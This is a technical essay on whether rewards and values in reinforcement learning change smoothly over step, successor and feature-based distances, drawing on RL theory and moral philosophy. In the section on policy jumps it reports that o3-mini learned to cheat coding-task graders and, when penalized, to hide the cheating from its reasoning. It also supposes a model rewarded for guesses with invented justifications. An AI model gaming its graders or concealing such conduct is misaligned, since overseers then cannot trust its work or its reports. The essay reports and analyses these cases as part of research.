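d(s, t) = (1 − c) · |ψ(s) − ψ(t)| + c · (average over actions a of W( P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a) )),

where c is between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance W uses d itself. This separates cell 10 from cell 4, because moving right leads to F from one and to cell 5 from the other. The ledge also affects the features of cells further away, though less and less.

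In a simulated grid, the one-step features changed only when an obstacle appeared right next to the agent, while the multi-step features also changed when obstacles were farther away. Agents that started from the multi-step features learned faster in mazes and in scans of real homes, and video clips playing in the background of a maze hardly affected them. But Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the one-step model may miss some of what the agent controls, and the multi-step distance can't recover a feature that has no effect on other features.

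Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove that inverse dynamics can lose information that the agent needs. In their counterexample, two states require different actions to reach a reward. Features that merge these states still reveal the action taken between each pair of consecutive states, so they achieve the highest possible score on the inverse-dynamics objective. But an agent with these features has to act the same way in both states, so value iteration, the planning procedure from the proof above, gets 0.5 instead of 1.0. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward doesn't help, because that reward can be the same in both states.

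Rakelly and colleagues found the same weakness in a simple video game where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The agent has no influence on the fruit, and features trained on inverse dynamics did not record the fruit's position accurately. Agents that used these features learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A self-driving car with such features might ignore traffic lights, since it doesn't control their colour.

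They also prove that features are sufficient for every reward if the present features and the action predict the next features. Such features have to keep everything predictable, including clouds, so they lose the main advantage of the family. They also only ensure that states with different values stay apart, not that the distance between them is large enough for a small Lipschitz constant.

### What happens at distance zero

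The Lipschitz inequality has a simple consequence for merged states. If d(s, t) = 0, then

|r(s) − r(t)| ≤ L · 0 = 0,

so the two rewards must be equal. If they differ at all, no finite Lipschitz constant exists. A reward can therefore be smooth over action-based features only if it ignores everything that the features leave out. A distance just above zero is hardly better. If two states are 0.001 apart and their rewards differ by 1, then L is at least 1,000.

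The counterexample of Rakelly and colleagues breaks the guarantee in a second way. Even when its two merged states have equal rewards, the same action takes them to states that are a positive distance apart. No finite expansion factor L_P allows this, because the distance between the merged states is zero. The distance of Rudolph and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts differences between the next states towards the distance between the present ones. With three actions and c = 0.9, L_P is at most 3.3, so it is finite, but it can still be far too large to satisfy the condition γL_P < 1.

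Exact step distances never merge two different states by putting them at distance zero, but methods may compute temporal distances from only some features. Yamada and colleagues compare only coordinates chosen in advance as relevant to the goal, so states that differ only in other ways are at distance zero. Successor representations can also merge states. Touati and colleagues start counting at the next state instead of the present one, so cells 9 and 10 have identical rows under the careful policy, though their rewards are 0.9 and 1.

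Temporal metric distillation deliberately sets the distance from a state to each action available in it to zero. This is harmless for finding the fastest route, but it means that value cannot be smooth on the combined space of states and actions. For example, being in cell 10 is worth 10 and moving right from there is worth −899, yet the distance from the first to the second is zero.

### A person behind a door

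Uncontrolled facts matter most when they decide whether an ordinary action does harm. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door, and a person may be standing behind it. The person comes and goes independently of the robot, with a 1% chance of a change at each time step. The robot's sensors can detect the person, since otherwise the two situations would be a single state and no distance could separate them. Here are the distances between the two situations, next to some pairs from the original corridor:

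| Pair of states | Successor representation (maximum 20) | Step distance | One-step action features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 9 and 10 | 2 | 1 | above 0 |
| Cells 4 and 10 | 9.4 | 6 | 0 |
| Cell 10 and F | 20 | 1 there, infinite back | above 0 |
| Person behind the door or not | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The entries in the first column are based on the careful policy in the corridor and a robot that only waits at the door. The entries for the action features also use the merging labels described above.

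The successor representation keeps the two situations at the door far apart because the person usually stays or stays away for a long time. If the person moved in and out randomly at every step, this distance would fall to 2, no matter how badly the door could hurt them. The step distance is 1 because a change is possible at any moment, while the successor distance corresponds to about 24 certain steps. If the person could never arrive or leave, both of these temporal distances would be infinite. A reward could then differ by any amount between the two situations, but the robot could not transfer anything it had learned, including how to turn the handle, from one to the other.

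Suppose the door swings open the same way whether or not it hits someone. The robot's push can be inferred from the door's position alone, so the smallest sufficient set of action features includes neither the person nor the injury. The multi-step version also leaves them out, because they don't affect where the door or the robot goes next. "Someone is hurt" and "nobody was there" are therefore at distance zero, even though the robot's action caused the injury. The features would include the person only if their body impeded the door.

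## Do human values change gradually between states that are close in this sense?

People value options, which is one reason to expect human values to change gradually between close states. If two states are only a few steps apart, a person can reach nearly the same things from both, so the two should be worth nearly the same. For example, a traveller one street from the station can catch almost every train that a traveller on the platform can.

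Part of this argument is provable. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can get from s to t in n steps. It can then go to t and do whatever is best from there, so

V*(s) ≥ γⁿ · V*(t).

With γ = 0.9, a state is worth at least 90% as much as any state the agent can reach from it in one step. This holds even if the reward is zero everywhere except in a single state, so the value of options can be smooth when the reward is not.

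However, the inequality only limits how much better t can be than s. t can still be much worse, unless there is also a short way back. The premise that nearby states offer nearly the same options holds for states that are close in both directions, but it can fail on a one-way step. For example, the agent can reach every other cell from cell 10 in the corridor, but it can't reach any other state once it is in F.

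The step distance also counts the agent's steps, but the options that matter are people's. A robot can lock a door in one step and unlock it in another, so the locked and unlocked states are close in both directions. But a person inside without a key loses almost all their options when the robot locks the door.

The premise that people value options is true but incomplete, because people also care about pain that passes without consequences and about how things came to be the way they are.

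### Five pairs that look alike

Some physically similar situations make good test cases. A robot surgeon may remove the appendix of a patient who agreed to the operation or of one who refused. A bicycle in a hallway may be bought or stolen. A painting may be the original or a perfect copy. Someone who promised to meet a friend at six may or may not arrive on time. A patient may be about to die or have just died. Most people see a large difference in value within each pair, though the two situations might look the same in a photograph.

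| Pair | What separates the two states | Last state they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Operation with or without consent | History, and a decision that the robot doesn't control | Just before the patient answers |
| Bought or stolen bicycle | History | Just before someone pays for it or takes it |
| Original or copy | History | Before either painting existed |
| Kept or broken promise | One step at the deadline, and history afterwards | Just before the deadline |
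| Patient before or after death | One step, with no way back | The patient just before death |

In an MDP, the reward can depend on the past only if the state contains a record of it. If the state doesn't record how someone got a bicycle, having bought it and having stolen it are the same state, and any reward function, smooth or not, assigns them the same reward.

If the state instead records everything that has ever happened, the two bicycles are infinitely far apart in both directions, because nobody can turn one past into another. The agent can't even return to an earlier state. The reward may differ between the two bicycles by any amount, as with a person behind the door who could never arrive or leave, but the agent can't transfer what it has learned from one to the other.

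Recording the past doesn't get rid of the jump in reward either. Let s be the last state that two histories share, n steps before the outcome t₁ and m steps before the outcome t₂. The reward can change by at most L · n on the way to t₁ and by at most L · m on the way to t₂, so

|r(t₁) − r(t₂)| ≤ L · (n + m).

If keeping the promise is better than breaking it by 50, and both outcomes are one step from the moment before the deadline, L must be at least 25. If the robot makes its first cut five steps after the patient could have said either yes or no, and the difference in value is 100, L must be at least 10. Only the two paintings allow a very small L, because their histories separated so long ago.

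A defender of smoothness can reply that the pairs look alike only because their descriptions leave out too much. The theft leaves an owner without a bicycle, and the broken promise leaves a friend waiting at the station. Once these facts are included, the states are no longer similar. This explains well why people care about the difference, but it doesn't increase the step distance, which counts actions rather than differences between states. Taking the bicycle requires the same number of actions whether or not the description mentions the owner.

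A distance based on features grows when the owner changes, if the owner is one of the features. But someone has to choose the features. If they include everything predictable, a change of owner counts no more than a change in the clouds. Choosing the features people care about requires knowledge of the reward, which the distance was supposed to avoid using.

Richer features also can't help if nobody is ever affected. The patient may have refused the operation and never find out that it took place. Most people think that the patient was still wronged, though someone who thinks that only experiences matter can say that nothing bad happened, and so keep the reward smooth. An agent that is supposed to respect human values can't ignore what most people think here just because a theorem needs a smooth reward.

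### Means that look smooth and ends that are not

Even where people's judgements seem to change gradually, they may not be about what people ultimately want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case vegetables are a means and health is the end. In an MDP, the reward represents the ends, while the value of a state also reflects means because it includes the rewards they lead to.

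The value of being near a goal changes gradually even if the goal is all-or-nothing. Suppose an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a state n steps from the goal has value 0.9ⁿ, which never changes by more than 0.1 per step, while the reward jumps from 0 to 1 on the last step. A person asked how good it is to be some number of streets from home might well give answers that vary smoothly with distance, even if only getting home matters to them.

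Common methods of learning a reward from people's choices don't separate reward from value. These methods assume that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state where each stretch ends. If both stretches start in the same state and last one step, the starting state's contribution cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The learning method wrongly treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

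In the example with the goal, the learned reward would therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 instead of 1, which would make human values look ten times smoother than they are. The error can also make them look less smooth. In the corridor, the rewards of cell 10 and F differ by 101, but their values differ by 1,010, because the fall has lasting consequences. So a reward learned from choices is poor evidence about how smooth human values are. When the reward is learned from longer stretches of behaviour, Marklund and colleagues expect it to be a mixture of reward and value, but they note that their formal definition of such a mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

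They also show that a small amount of mixing can do a lot of damage. In their example, an agent waits in a common state with reward 0 until it reaches an intermediate state with reward −1. It can then move to a goal with reward M, which sends it back to the common state. Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose a proxy wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while moving on earns about 1, so the agent stays and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

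Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that other researchers trained on a learned reward. The agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung is close to success and easy to return to.

A designer who assumes that the true reward is smooth can cause the same problem without any learning. If the goal has reward 1 and L is 0.1, every state one step from the goal must have a reward of at least 0.9. With γ = 0.9, an agent that waits next to the goal forever collects at least 9. If the reward there is exactly 0.9 and the agent goes on to the goal, where the episode ends, it collects only 1.8. If only the goal had a reward, the agent would have to reach it to collect anything.

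### Hypersensitivity

Moral philosophers have a different reason to expect values to change gradually. *Sorites on What Matters* (Pummer, 2022) uses "hypersensitivity" for cases in which a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another kind. One example is a person who deserves hell instead of heaven for uttering one more mild obscenity. Another is a life that is radically better than an otherwise identical one because it contains one fewer stubbed toe. Pummer finds hypersensitivity deeply puzzling and thinks that implying it counts heavily against a moral theory.

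Hypersensitivity violates the principle that a large difference in value requires a large difference in the underlying facts. A smooth reward satisfies a numerical version of this principle, where d(s, t) measures how much the facts differ.

Spectrum arguments rely on the principle to lead from one extreme to another through many small steps. *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (Pummer, 2017) discusses one about pain. It uses a finite series of pain intensities, from torture down to a mildly annoying hangnail, each just noticeably milder than the one before. For any period of pain at one intensity, it seems that some much longer period at the next intensity down would be worse. If "worse than" is transitive, then some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

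Most people reject this conclusion. One way to avoid it is to accept hypersensitivity, meaning that somewhere in the series, a barely noticeable reduction in pain outweighs any increase in duration. For example, ten years at one intensity might be worse than a billion years at the next one down. Another way is to limit how much duration can matter, so that extra years of pain eventually add almost nothing. Pummer finds both very implausible. He thinks calling the two periods "on a par", so that neither is worse, is only slightly better. He also resists giving up transitivity, and admits that every remaining option is counterintuitive.

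If Pummer is right, values don't jump between states that differ only slightly. But states that are one step apart may differ a great deal, and he explicitly sets such cases aside. He doesn't count it as hypersensitivity when a feather tips a balanced scale and knocks over a row of dominoes, because the feather causes many further differences that together make the large difference. He also doesn't count a building collapsing when a brick is removed from its middle.

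Pummer treats legal limits in a similar way. A person who turns 18 and gains the right to vote is a day older, but has also reached an age limit set by law. In a footnote, Pummer extends this to promises. Someone who promised to arrive by six and is a minute late has also failed to do what they promised.

These exclusions make sense in moral philosophy, but they remove most of the support for smoothness over the step distance. An agent's next action may, like the feather, cause a large change. The fall from cell 10 to F takes one step but is a large physical change, so Pummer's principle allows a huge difference in value between the two states. The same is true of death, the broken promise and the stolen bicycle. The principle supports smoothness only over a distance that measures how much has changed, including what the change causes and what people have agreed beforehand.

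### Goods that outweigh any amount of others

Some people would deny even that much, because they believe that enough of one good, such as autonomy, is worth more than any amount of another, such as trivial pleasure. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) distinguishes two versions of this idea. A good is strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other, and weakly superior if some number of units of it is.

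Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if a finite series of small steps leads from one good to another, and the first good is weakly superior to the last, then some good in the series must be weakly superior to the next one. They assume only that "at least as good as" is transitive and that any two things are comparable.

The proof assumes that some amount of the first good is better than any amount of the last. If the first good is not weakly superior to the second, some amount of the second is at least as good as that amount of the first, and so is also better than any amount of the last. The second good is then weakly superior to the last, and the same reasoning applies to the second and third goods, and so on down the sequence. If no earlier good is weakly superior to the next, the second-to-last must be weakly superior to the last.

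Weak superiority does not require a large difference, so this does not prove that there has to be a cliff. In an example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the one before. Any number of units of the third good is then worth less than 4, so one unit of the first is strongly superior to it. But no good is strongly superior to its neighbour, because three units of the second are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit of the second.

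The same rule works with much smaller differences. If one unit of a good is worth 5 and one unit of another is worth 4.99, nine units of the first are worth about 9.9805, while no number of units of the second is worth more than 9.98. The first is therefore weakly superior, although single units of the two are almost equal in value.

Discounting has a similar effect in an MDP. With γ = 0.9, a hangnail with a reward of −1 per step adds up to −10 if it lasts forever, so a single step of torture with a reward of −11 is worse than a hangnail of any length. The reward per step can still change gradually from hangnail to torture, so a person with a smooth reward can believe that torture is worse than any hangnail, however long. But this is possible only because later pain counts for less and less, which is a version of the limit on duration that Pummer rejects.

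Without such a limit, the break becomes more serious. Many people would accept that replacing a part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) proves that under this condition every weakly superior good is also strongly superior. Somewhere in the series, a single unit of one good must then be better than any number of units of the next, however small the step between them. This is hard to believe of two pains that a person can barely tell apart. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that in such cases there may be no superior goods, or that superiority may not be the radical difference it seems, and both suggestions favour gradual values.

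### Vague and unknown thresholds

One could also accept that thresholds exist but deny that they are sharp. A heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes enough grains, but no particular grain makes the difference. Pummer, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, thinks this is not very puzzling, because "heap" and "not a heap" can be two descriptions of the same pile. A reward for heaps could decline as grains are removed.

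Consciousness seems different, because Pummer finds it plausible that at each moment there either is or isn't something it is like to be a patient slowly losing consciousness under an anaesthetic, even if it may be hard to say when consciousness ends. The value of a dying patient's state could therefore decline gradually or drop at one moment, depending on which of these cases death resembles. The other test pairs are less vague, since the patient either agreed to the operation or didn't.

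An agent may also be uncertain where a threshold lies. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs at exactly one of 50 steps, and the agent considers all 50 equally likely. Before it starts, the expected reward falls by 2 with each step, so the Lipschitz constant of the expected reward is 2, while that of the true reward is 100. An agent that maximizes expected reward should use the smaller constant when comparing how far to go.

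But this smoothness comes from the agent not knowing where the threshold is. If the agent learns that the threshold lies within a particular stretch of five steps, the expected reward falls by 20 with each step. And whatever the agent believes, one step lowers the actual reward by 100. Pummer makes a similar point about thresholds whose location is indeterminate. The indeterminacy makes the jump's location less arbitrary, but there is still a jump.

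### Smooth values can still be fragile

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by a slightly wrong description of human values could be almost worthless. In one of his examples, the description leaves out only the human dislike of boredom, and the resulting future repeats a single excellent experience forever. This does not contradict smoothness, which concerns small changes in the state, not in the description of values. The reference article *complexity of value* connects fragility with the idea that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that specifies them is long.

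A reward can be smooth, changing little between nearby states, and still be fragile, so that an agent does badly when it maximizes an altered version of that reward. Suppose that an agent distributes 90 units of resources among people's ten needs, and that the reward is the number of units the least satisfied need receives. Each step moves one unit from one need to another, so the reward is smooth, changing by at most 1 per step. It is highest, at 9, when each need gets 9 units. If the version that the agent maximizes leaves out one need, the agent gives 10 units to each of the other nine and nothing to the tenth, and the true reward is 0.

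A reward can also be rough without being fragile in this way. If even cells in a corridor have reward 1 and odd cells have reward 0, the reward jumps at every step, but an agent that believes the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 still prefers the even cells. More generally, if the described reward is wrong by at most ε in every state, an agent that maximizes it loses at most 2ε per step on average. Fragility therefore requires a description that is very wrong somewhere, even if the mistake takes only a few words to correct. Neither proving nor refuting fragility would settle whether the reward is smooth over the step distance.

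## Where do cliffs come from, and can they be ignored at small scale?

Two nearby states can differ sharply in reward, value or best action, and a jump in one does not imply a jump in the others. The value can stay smooth despite jumps in the reward, as in the earlier example of two jumps that cancel, and it can also jump where the reward is smooth.

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent on a line that tries to get below −1 without passing −2. Each step multiplies its position by 1.01, which drives it away from 0. The agent can shift itself by up to 0.01, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.005. From any position between −2 and 0.5, the agent can reach the target whatever the disturbance does. From 0.5 upwards, the drift and the disturbance can cancel its largest shift, so in the worst case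 it never reaches the target. The reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the agent's undiscounted score is roughly the best reward it ever gets. When the starting position reaches 0.5, this score drops from about 0.5 to −1.5.

Discounting removes the jump. In the worst case, an agent that starts at 0.499 needs about 735 steps to reach the target. With γ = 0.99, a reward that far away is discounted to less than a thousandth of its size, so the value falls gradually to zero as the start approaches 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that their value is Lipschitz whenever γL_P is below 1, and that it is positive exactly where the agent can reach the target safely. But close to 0.5 the value is so small that a slight error in learning it could hide whether the agent can reach the target.

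### Jumps in the best action

The best action can jump even where the value is continuous. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a car that approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass on the left if it is slightly left of centre and on the right if it is slightly right of centre. At the centre both routes are equally good, so the value has no jump there. But if the steering angle varies continuously with the car's position, then from some position in between the car drives straight ahead and hits the obstacle. Zou and colleagues prove that if the possible starting points surround the obstacle and the goal lies to one side of it, no continuous policy is safe from all of them.

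Zou and colleagues simulated cars that started at the centre and one centimetre to either side. A policy that chose between separate manoeuvres avoided the obstacle from all three starts, but a continuous policy hit it from at least one. A real robot with a continuous policy also collided when it started from the centre. Zou and colleagues say earlier studies missed the problem because random tests rarely include such starts.

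Local generalization still works in this example if the agent copies an action from a single neighbour, because a car one centimetre right of centre loses almost nothing by passing on the left. Averaging the actions of two neighbours fails, because the average is a bad action in both states.

The best policy can also jump when the states stay the same and the reward changes slightly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies this in language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. There are finitely many texts of limited length, so every reward is continuous, much as every reward in a finite MDP is Lipschitz in the step distance. Xu therefore looks to ties between actions to explain the instability.

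If the reward changes by at most ε everywhere, Q* changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). If the best action is unique in every state, and stays unique for all slightly different rewards, the best policy also changes continuously. With finitely many tokens, a small enough change in the reward therefore leaves the best token in a given state unchanged.

If two actions tie, however, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the policy from one to the other. To prove this, Xu raises the Q* of one tied action by ε and solves for a reward that produces the new Q*. This reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but it makes the raised action the only best one. A policy that chose evenly between the two actions then has to move half of its probability to the raised one, however small ε is.

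Such a jump does little harm by itself, since the two actions still differ by only ε. It becomes harmful when the reward leaves out something people care about. Suppose a reward for correct answers gives equal credit to honest reasoning and to a guess with an invented justification. A tiny change in the reward can then determine which of the two the model learns. The omission causes the damage, and the tie only makes it hard to predict.

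Xu proves that a bonus for randomness restores continuity. With a weight of τ on this bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes future bonuses. A reward change of ε can move at most ε / (2τ(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state. This limit can be weak. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, it allows a reward change of 0.001 to move half of the probability. The randomness that makes the policy stable also makes it sometimes choose worse actions.

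Xu's claims about trained models are more speculative. One example comes from experiments in which OpenAI's o3-mini learned to solve coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether the tests passed, attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up experiment, researchers also penalized reasoning that looked like cheating, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Xu interprets this as a jump between policies but concedes that how much the reward changed is unknown.

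In Xu's own experiments, slightly modifying one of three reward models considerably changed a 72-billion-parameter model's scores on safety benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Both results fit the theory, but Xu acknowledges that noise in training can also make two runs differ and that the theory still lacks a systematic empirical test.

### Why goals make the value jump

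Jumps in value threaten the guarantee on value loss more directly, and they are normal in tasks with a goal. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a swimmer in a river. The swimmer starts at 0 on a line from −1 to 1. Each stroke moves the swimmer by a chosen amount, up to a maximum, and the current then carries the swimmer a little to the left. The episode ends with a large reward at 1 or a small one at −1.

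Suppose the strongest stroke is 0.15, the current is 0.05, the large reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. The swimmer then gains at most 0.1 per step, and its value is 0.9ⁿ if the goal is n steps away:

| Position | Steps to the goal | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to just under 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 to just under 0.8 | 3 | 0.729 |

The value is constant within each stretch and jumps wherever the goal becomes one step further away. The dynamics are continuous, since two swimmers who start close together and make the same stroke stay equally close. The jumps come from the edge of the goal, where the reward switches on. From just below 0.9, even the strongest stroke ends just short of this edge, so the jump appears again at 0.9, slightly reduced by discounting, then at 0.8, and so on. Q* also jumps with the action, because at 0.9 a stroke slightly weaker than the strongest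 misses the goal.

The value jumps, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. When Gottesman and colleagues added a little random noise to the movement, the jumps became slopes, but these were still much steeper than the overall trend. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* allows sparse rewards, which are zero except at a few critical steps, but in a continuous space its Lipschitz assumption rules out a reward that switches on at the edge of a goal.

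Gottesman and colleagues then tested an existing algorithm with different values of the Lipschitz constant L, which it has to be given, and added up its rewards over 50 episodes. Algorithms of this kind calculate the most an untried action could be worth by taking the value of a known action and adding L times the distance between the two. The algorithm did best with L near 1, which is about the slope of the value, ignoring the jumps. With a much larger L it explored too much, because almost any untried action might have been excellent. With a much smaller L it explored badly, and its results were poor and erratic. No finite L is correct here, so the theory rules out even the setting that worked best.

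### How large can the jumps be?

Gottesman and colleagues replace the assumption that the value is smooth with one about the distance. They assume that for any two states at most d_min apart, the agent has a way of getting from one to the other within k steps. It may fail with probability δ, but then it must still be within d_min of its destination, so that it can try again. Their Theorem 1 then limits the difference in value between the two states:

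|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − δγᵏ) · ( V_max − r_min / (1 − γ) ),

where V_max is the larger of the two values and r_min is the lowest reward anywhere.

The proof extends the earlier argument that a state is worth at least γⁿ times as much as any state n steps away. An agent in the worse state can head for the better one and try again whenever it misses, receiving at least r_min at each step. Averaging over the number of attempts gives the formula.

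When k = 1, arrival is certain and no rewards are negative, this is the limit found earlier, which is 10% of the larger value for γ = 0.9. If the agent arrives only half the time, the limit rises to about 18%. In the corridor with a second wall instead of the ledge, cells 1 and 2 are worth about 6.5 and 7.1. They differ by 0.61, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.71.

The reward itself may jump between neighbouring states. For k = 1 and certain arrival, the limit simplifies to (1 − γ) · V_max − r_min. If one cell of the walled corridor had a reward of −100, its value could be at most 101 below its neighbours' values, because the agent can leave after one step.

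Gottesman and colleagues state the theorem for Q*, but their proof lets the agent choose its first move, so it only establishes the limit for V*. This difference matters in the river example. At position 0.9, the strongest stroke to the right is worth 0.9. The strongest stroke to the left takes the swimmer to 0.7 and is worth 0.656, which is 27% less, even though both strokes start from the same state and every point within 0.1 is one step away. To limit the loss from a wrong action, we need an extra condition, for example that the agent can undo the action. If undoing it takes k steps and no reward is negative, the action is worth at least γᵏ⁺¹ times the value of the state. For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 19% of that value.

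The new assumption is easier to check than the smoothness of Q*, because it concerns only movement. It still excludes some natural distances, such as straight-line distance in a maze, where two points on opposite sides of a wall are close but the way round may be long. Gottesman and colleagues also relax the condition on failed attempts. If attempts fail 10% of the time, a failure may carry the agent several times d_min away, as long as the agent makes progress on average. With continuous random noise, the agent almost never lands on an exact point, so they must assume a limit on how much Q* varies over the scale of the noise. They admit this brings back part of what they criticize, though the new assumption still allows jumps.

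None of these changes makes the assumption hold at the ledge. An agent in F can never reach cell 10, so no k exists and the theorem sets no limit for this pair.

### Ignoring short distances

Where the jumps are small, one can try to leave them out. Gottesman and colleagues define a coarse-grained constant, which compares only points that are at least some length α apart:

L_α = the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / d(x, y) over all pairs with d(x, y) ≥ α.

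For a bounded function, L_α is always finite, and it approaches the ordinary Lipschitz constant as α shrinks to zero. In the river example, the value has L_α = 1.9 for α = 0.1 and about 1.4 for α = 0.2. Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 2 for α = 0.1, which is close to the true 1.9.

If two points are a distance d > α apart, their values differ by at most L_α · d, as with an ordinary Lipschitz constant. For closer points, L_α doesn't limit the difference directly, so the proof compares both with a third point at least α away from each. The limit becomes L_α · (d + 2α), which doesn't shrink to zero as the points approach each other. Even with unlimited data, a gap of 2αL_α remains between the highest and lowest values a point could have. In the river with α = 0.1, this gap is 0.38, although no value exceeds 1.

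L_α is therefore most useful early in learning, when the agent has seen few states and most of them are far apart. If L_α is at most half of L, using it improves the guarantee of an exploration algorithm called ZoomRL for at least the first 2/(3α) episodes, or about 67 episodes if α = 0.01. An earlier version of the paper, *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021), also describes a cruder method that replaces L with L_α. The resulting limits can be wrong by up to 2αL_α near known points. The river experiment used this method and the errors did no harm, but the worst outcome in the river is a small reward.

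In the corridor, coarse-graining hides harmless steps. Suppose, as before, that the reward is 1 in even cells and 0 in odd cells. With γ = 0.9, staying put is worth 10 or 0, and the Lipschitz constant of this value is 10. With α = 2, neighbouring cells are no longer compared, and L_α is only 3.3. The original ledge is too large to hide. Cell 9 is two steps from F, and staying in it is worth 1,009 more than being in F, so L_α is still about 505.

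A narrow cliff is easier to miss. Suppose the corridor is a continuous floor ten metres long, where the value of staying put rises by 1 per metre. A crack one centimetre wide lies at 5.2 metres, and falling into it is worth −1,000. For α = 1 metre, the exact L_α is about 1,000 per metre, because there is safe floor one metre from the crack. The resulting limit is correct but useless, because it allows two points that almost touch to differ in value by 2,000.

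In practice the designer has to estimate L_α. A designer who measured the value every half metre would miss the crack and estimate L_α at 1 per metre. Every point on the floor is within 25 centimetres of a measured one, so the designer would conclude that no point is more than 2.25 worse than the nearest measurement. An agent that relied on this bound could walk into the crack.

Gottesman and colleagues prove that samples can give a valid upper limit on L_α, which is impossible for L because a steep slope can lie between samples however closely they are spaced. But their proof requires a known bound on how much the value can change between neighbouring points, which they take from Theorem 1. If the agent can climb out of the crack in one step, the theorem gives this bound, and the optimal value in the crack is lower than outside it by little more than one step's harm. If the agent can't climb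 out, the theorem doesn't apply, and safe measurements on both sides of the crack are no evidence that the floor between them is safe.

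## What does an irreversible event do to the distance?

When an agent falls into a crack and can't climb out, the step distance back is infinite. In the corridor, F is one step from cell 10, but cell 10 is infinitely far from F. Most theorems about smooth rewards, however, assume a metric, which has only one distance for each pair of states. Many learned distances are also symmetric, and Steccanella and colleagues point out that symmetric distances can't represent irreversible dynamics. To use these theorems or symmetric distances, the designer has to replace the two distances between each pair of states with one.

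### Making one distance out of two

The designer could use the shorter direction as the distance, which leaves the reward's Lipschitz constant at 101. Learning a symmetric distance from recordings gives the same result, because one recorded fall shows that F is at most one step from cell 10, and a symmetric distance must then be at most one step in the other direction too.

Using the longer direction as the distance puts cell 10 and F infinitely far apart. Their rewards may then differ by any amount, so the fall counts as smooth and the constant drops to 0.1. But the dynamics are not smooth under this distance. If one agent in cell 9 and another in cell 10 both move right, they go from one step apart to infinitely far apart. No finite expansion factor L_P allows this, so the theorem gives no bound on the value loss. Adding the two directions doesn't help, because the sum is also infinite.

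A bounded distance avoids infinite values. One example is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of steps from one state to another. It still obeys the triangle inequality, and it equals 1 when the second state can't be reached from the first. If we measure each pair in its longer direction, cell 10 and F are at distance 1 and neighbouring cells are at distance 0.1. The Lipschitz constant is again 101, which allows the rewards of neighbouring cells to differ by up to 10.1, although they actually differ by 0.1. Without F, the constant would be about 1.5 and would allow a difference of about 0.15.

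A base closer to 1 solves this only if it suits the reward of F. With 1 − 0.999ⁿ, neighbouring cells are 0.001 apart, so a constant of 101 allows them to differ by 0.101, which is almost exactly right. But if the reward of F were −10,000, the same distance would allow them to differ by 10. A designer who doesn't know the reward therefore can't choose the right base.

| Distance | Between cell 10 and F | Lipschitz constant of the reward | Allowed difference between neighbouring cells | Expansion factor |
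|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, shorter direction | 1 | 101 | 101 | 2 |
| Steps, longer direction | infinite | 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite |
| 1 − 0.9ⁿ, longer direction | 1 | 101 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 1 − 0.999ⁿ, longer direction | 1 | 101 | 0.101 | 1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on value requires an expansion factor below about 1.11. None of the four distances comes close.

Another difficulty is that neural networks trained to predict distances usually give a finite number even where the true distance is infinite. In *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, Wang and Isola trained networks to predict how many links a reader must follow to get from one web page to another. For pairs with no route, one version of their method predicted about 118 links on average and another about 90. Training compared 0.9 raised to the predicted distance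 with 0.9 raised to the true distance, which is 0 when the true distance is infinite. Since 0.9¹¹⁸ is already about 0.000004, a larger prediction would barely have reduced the error.

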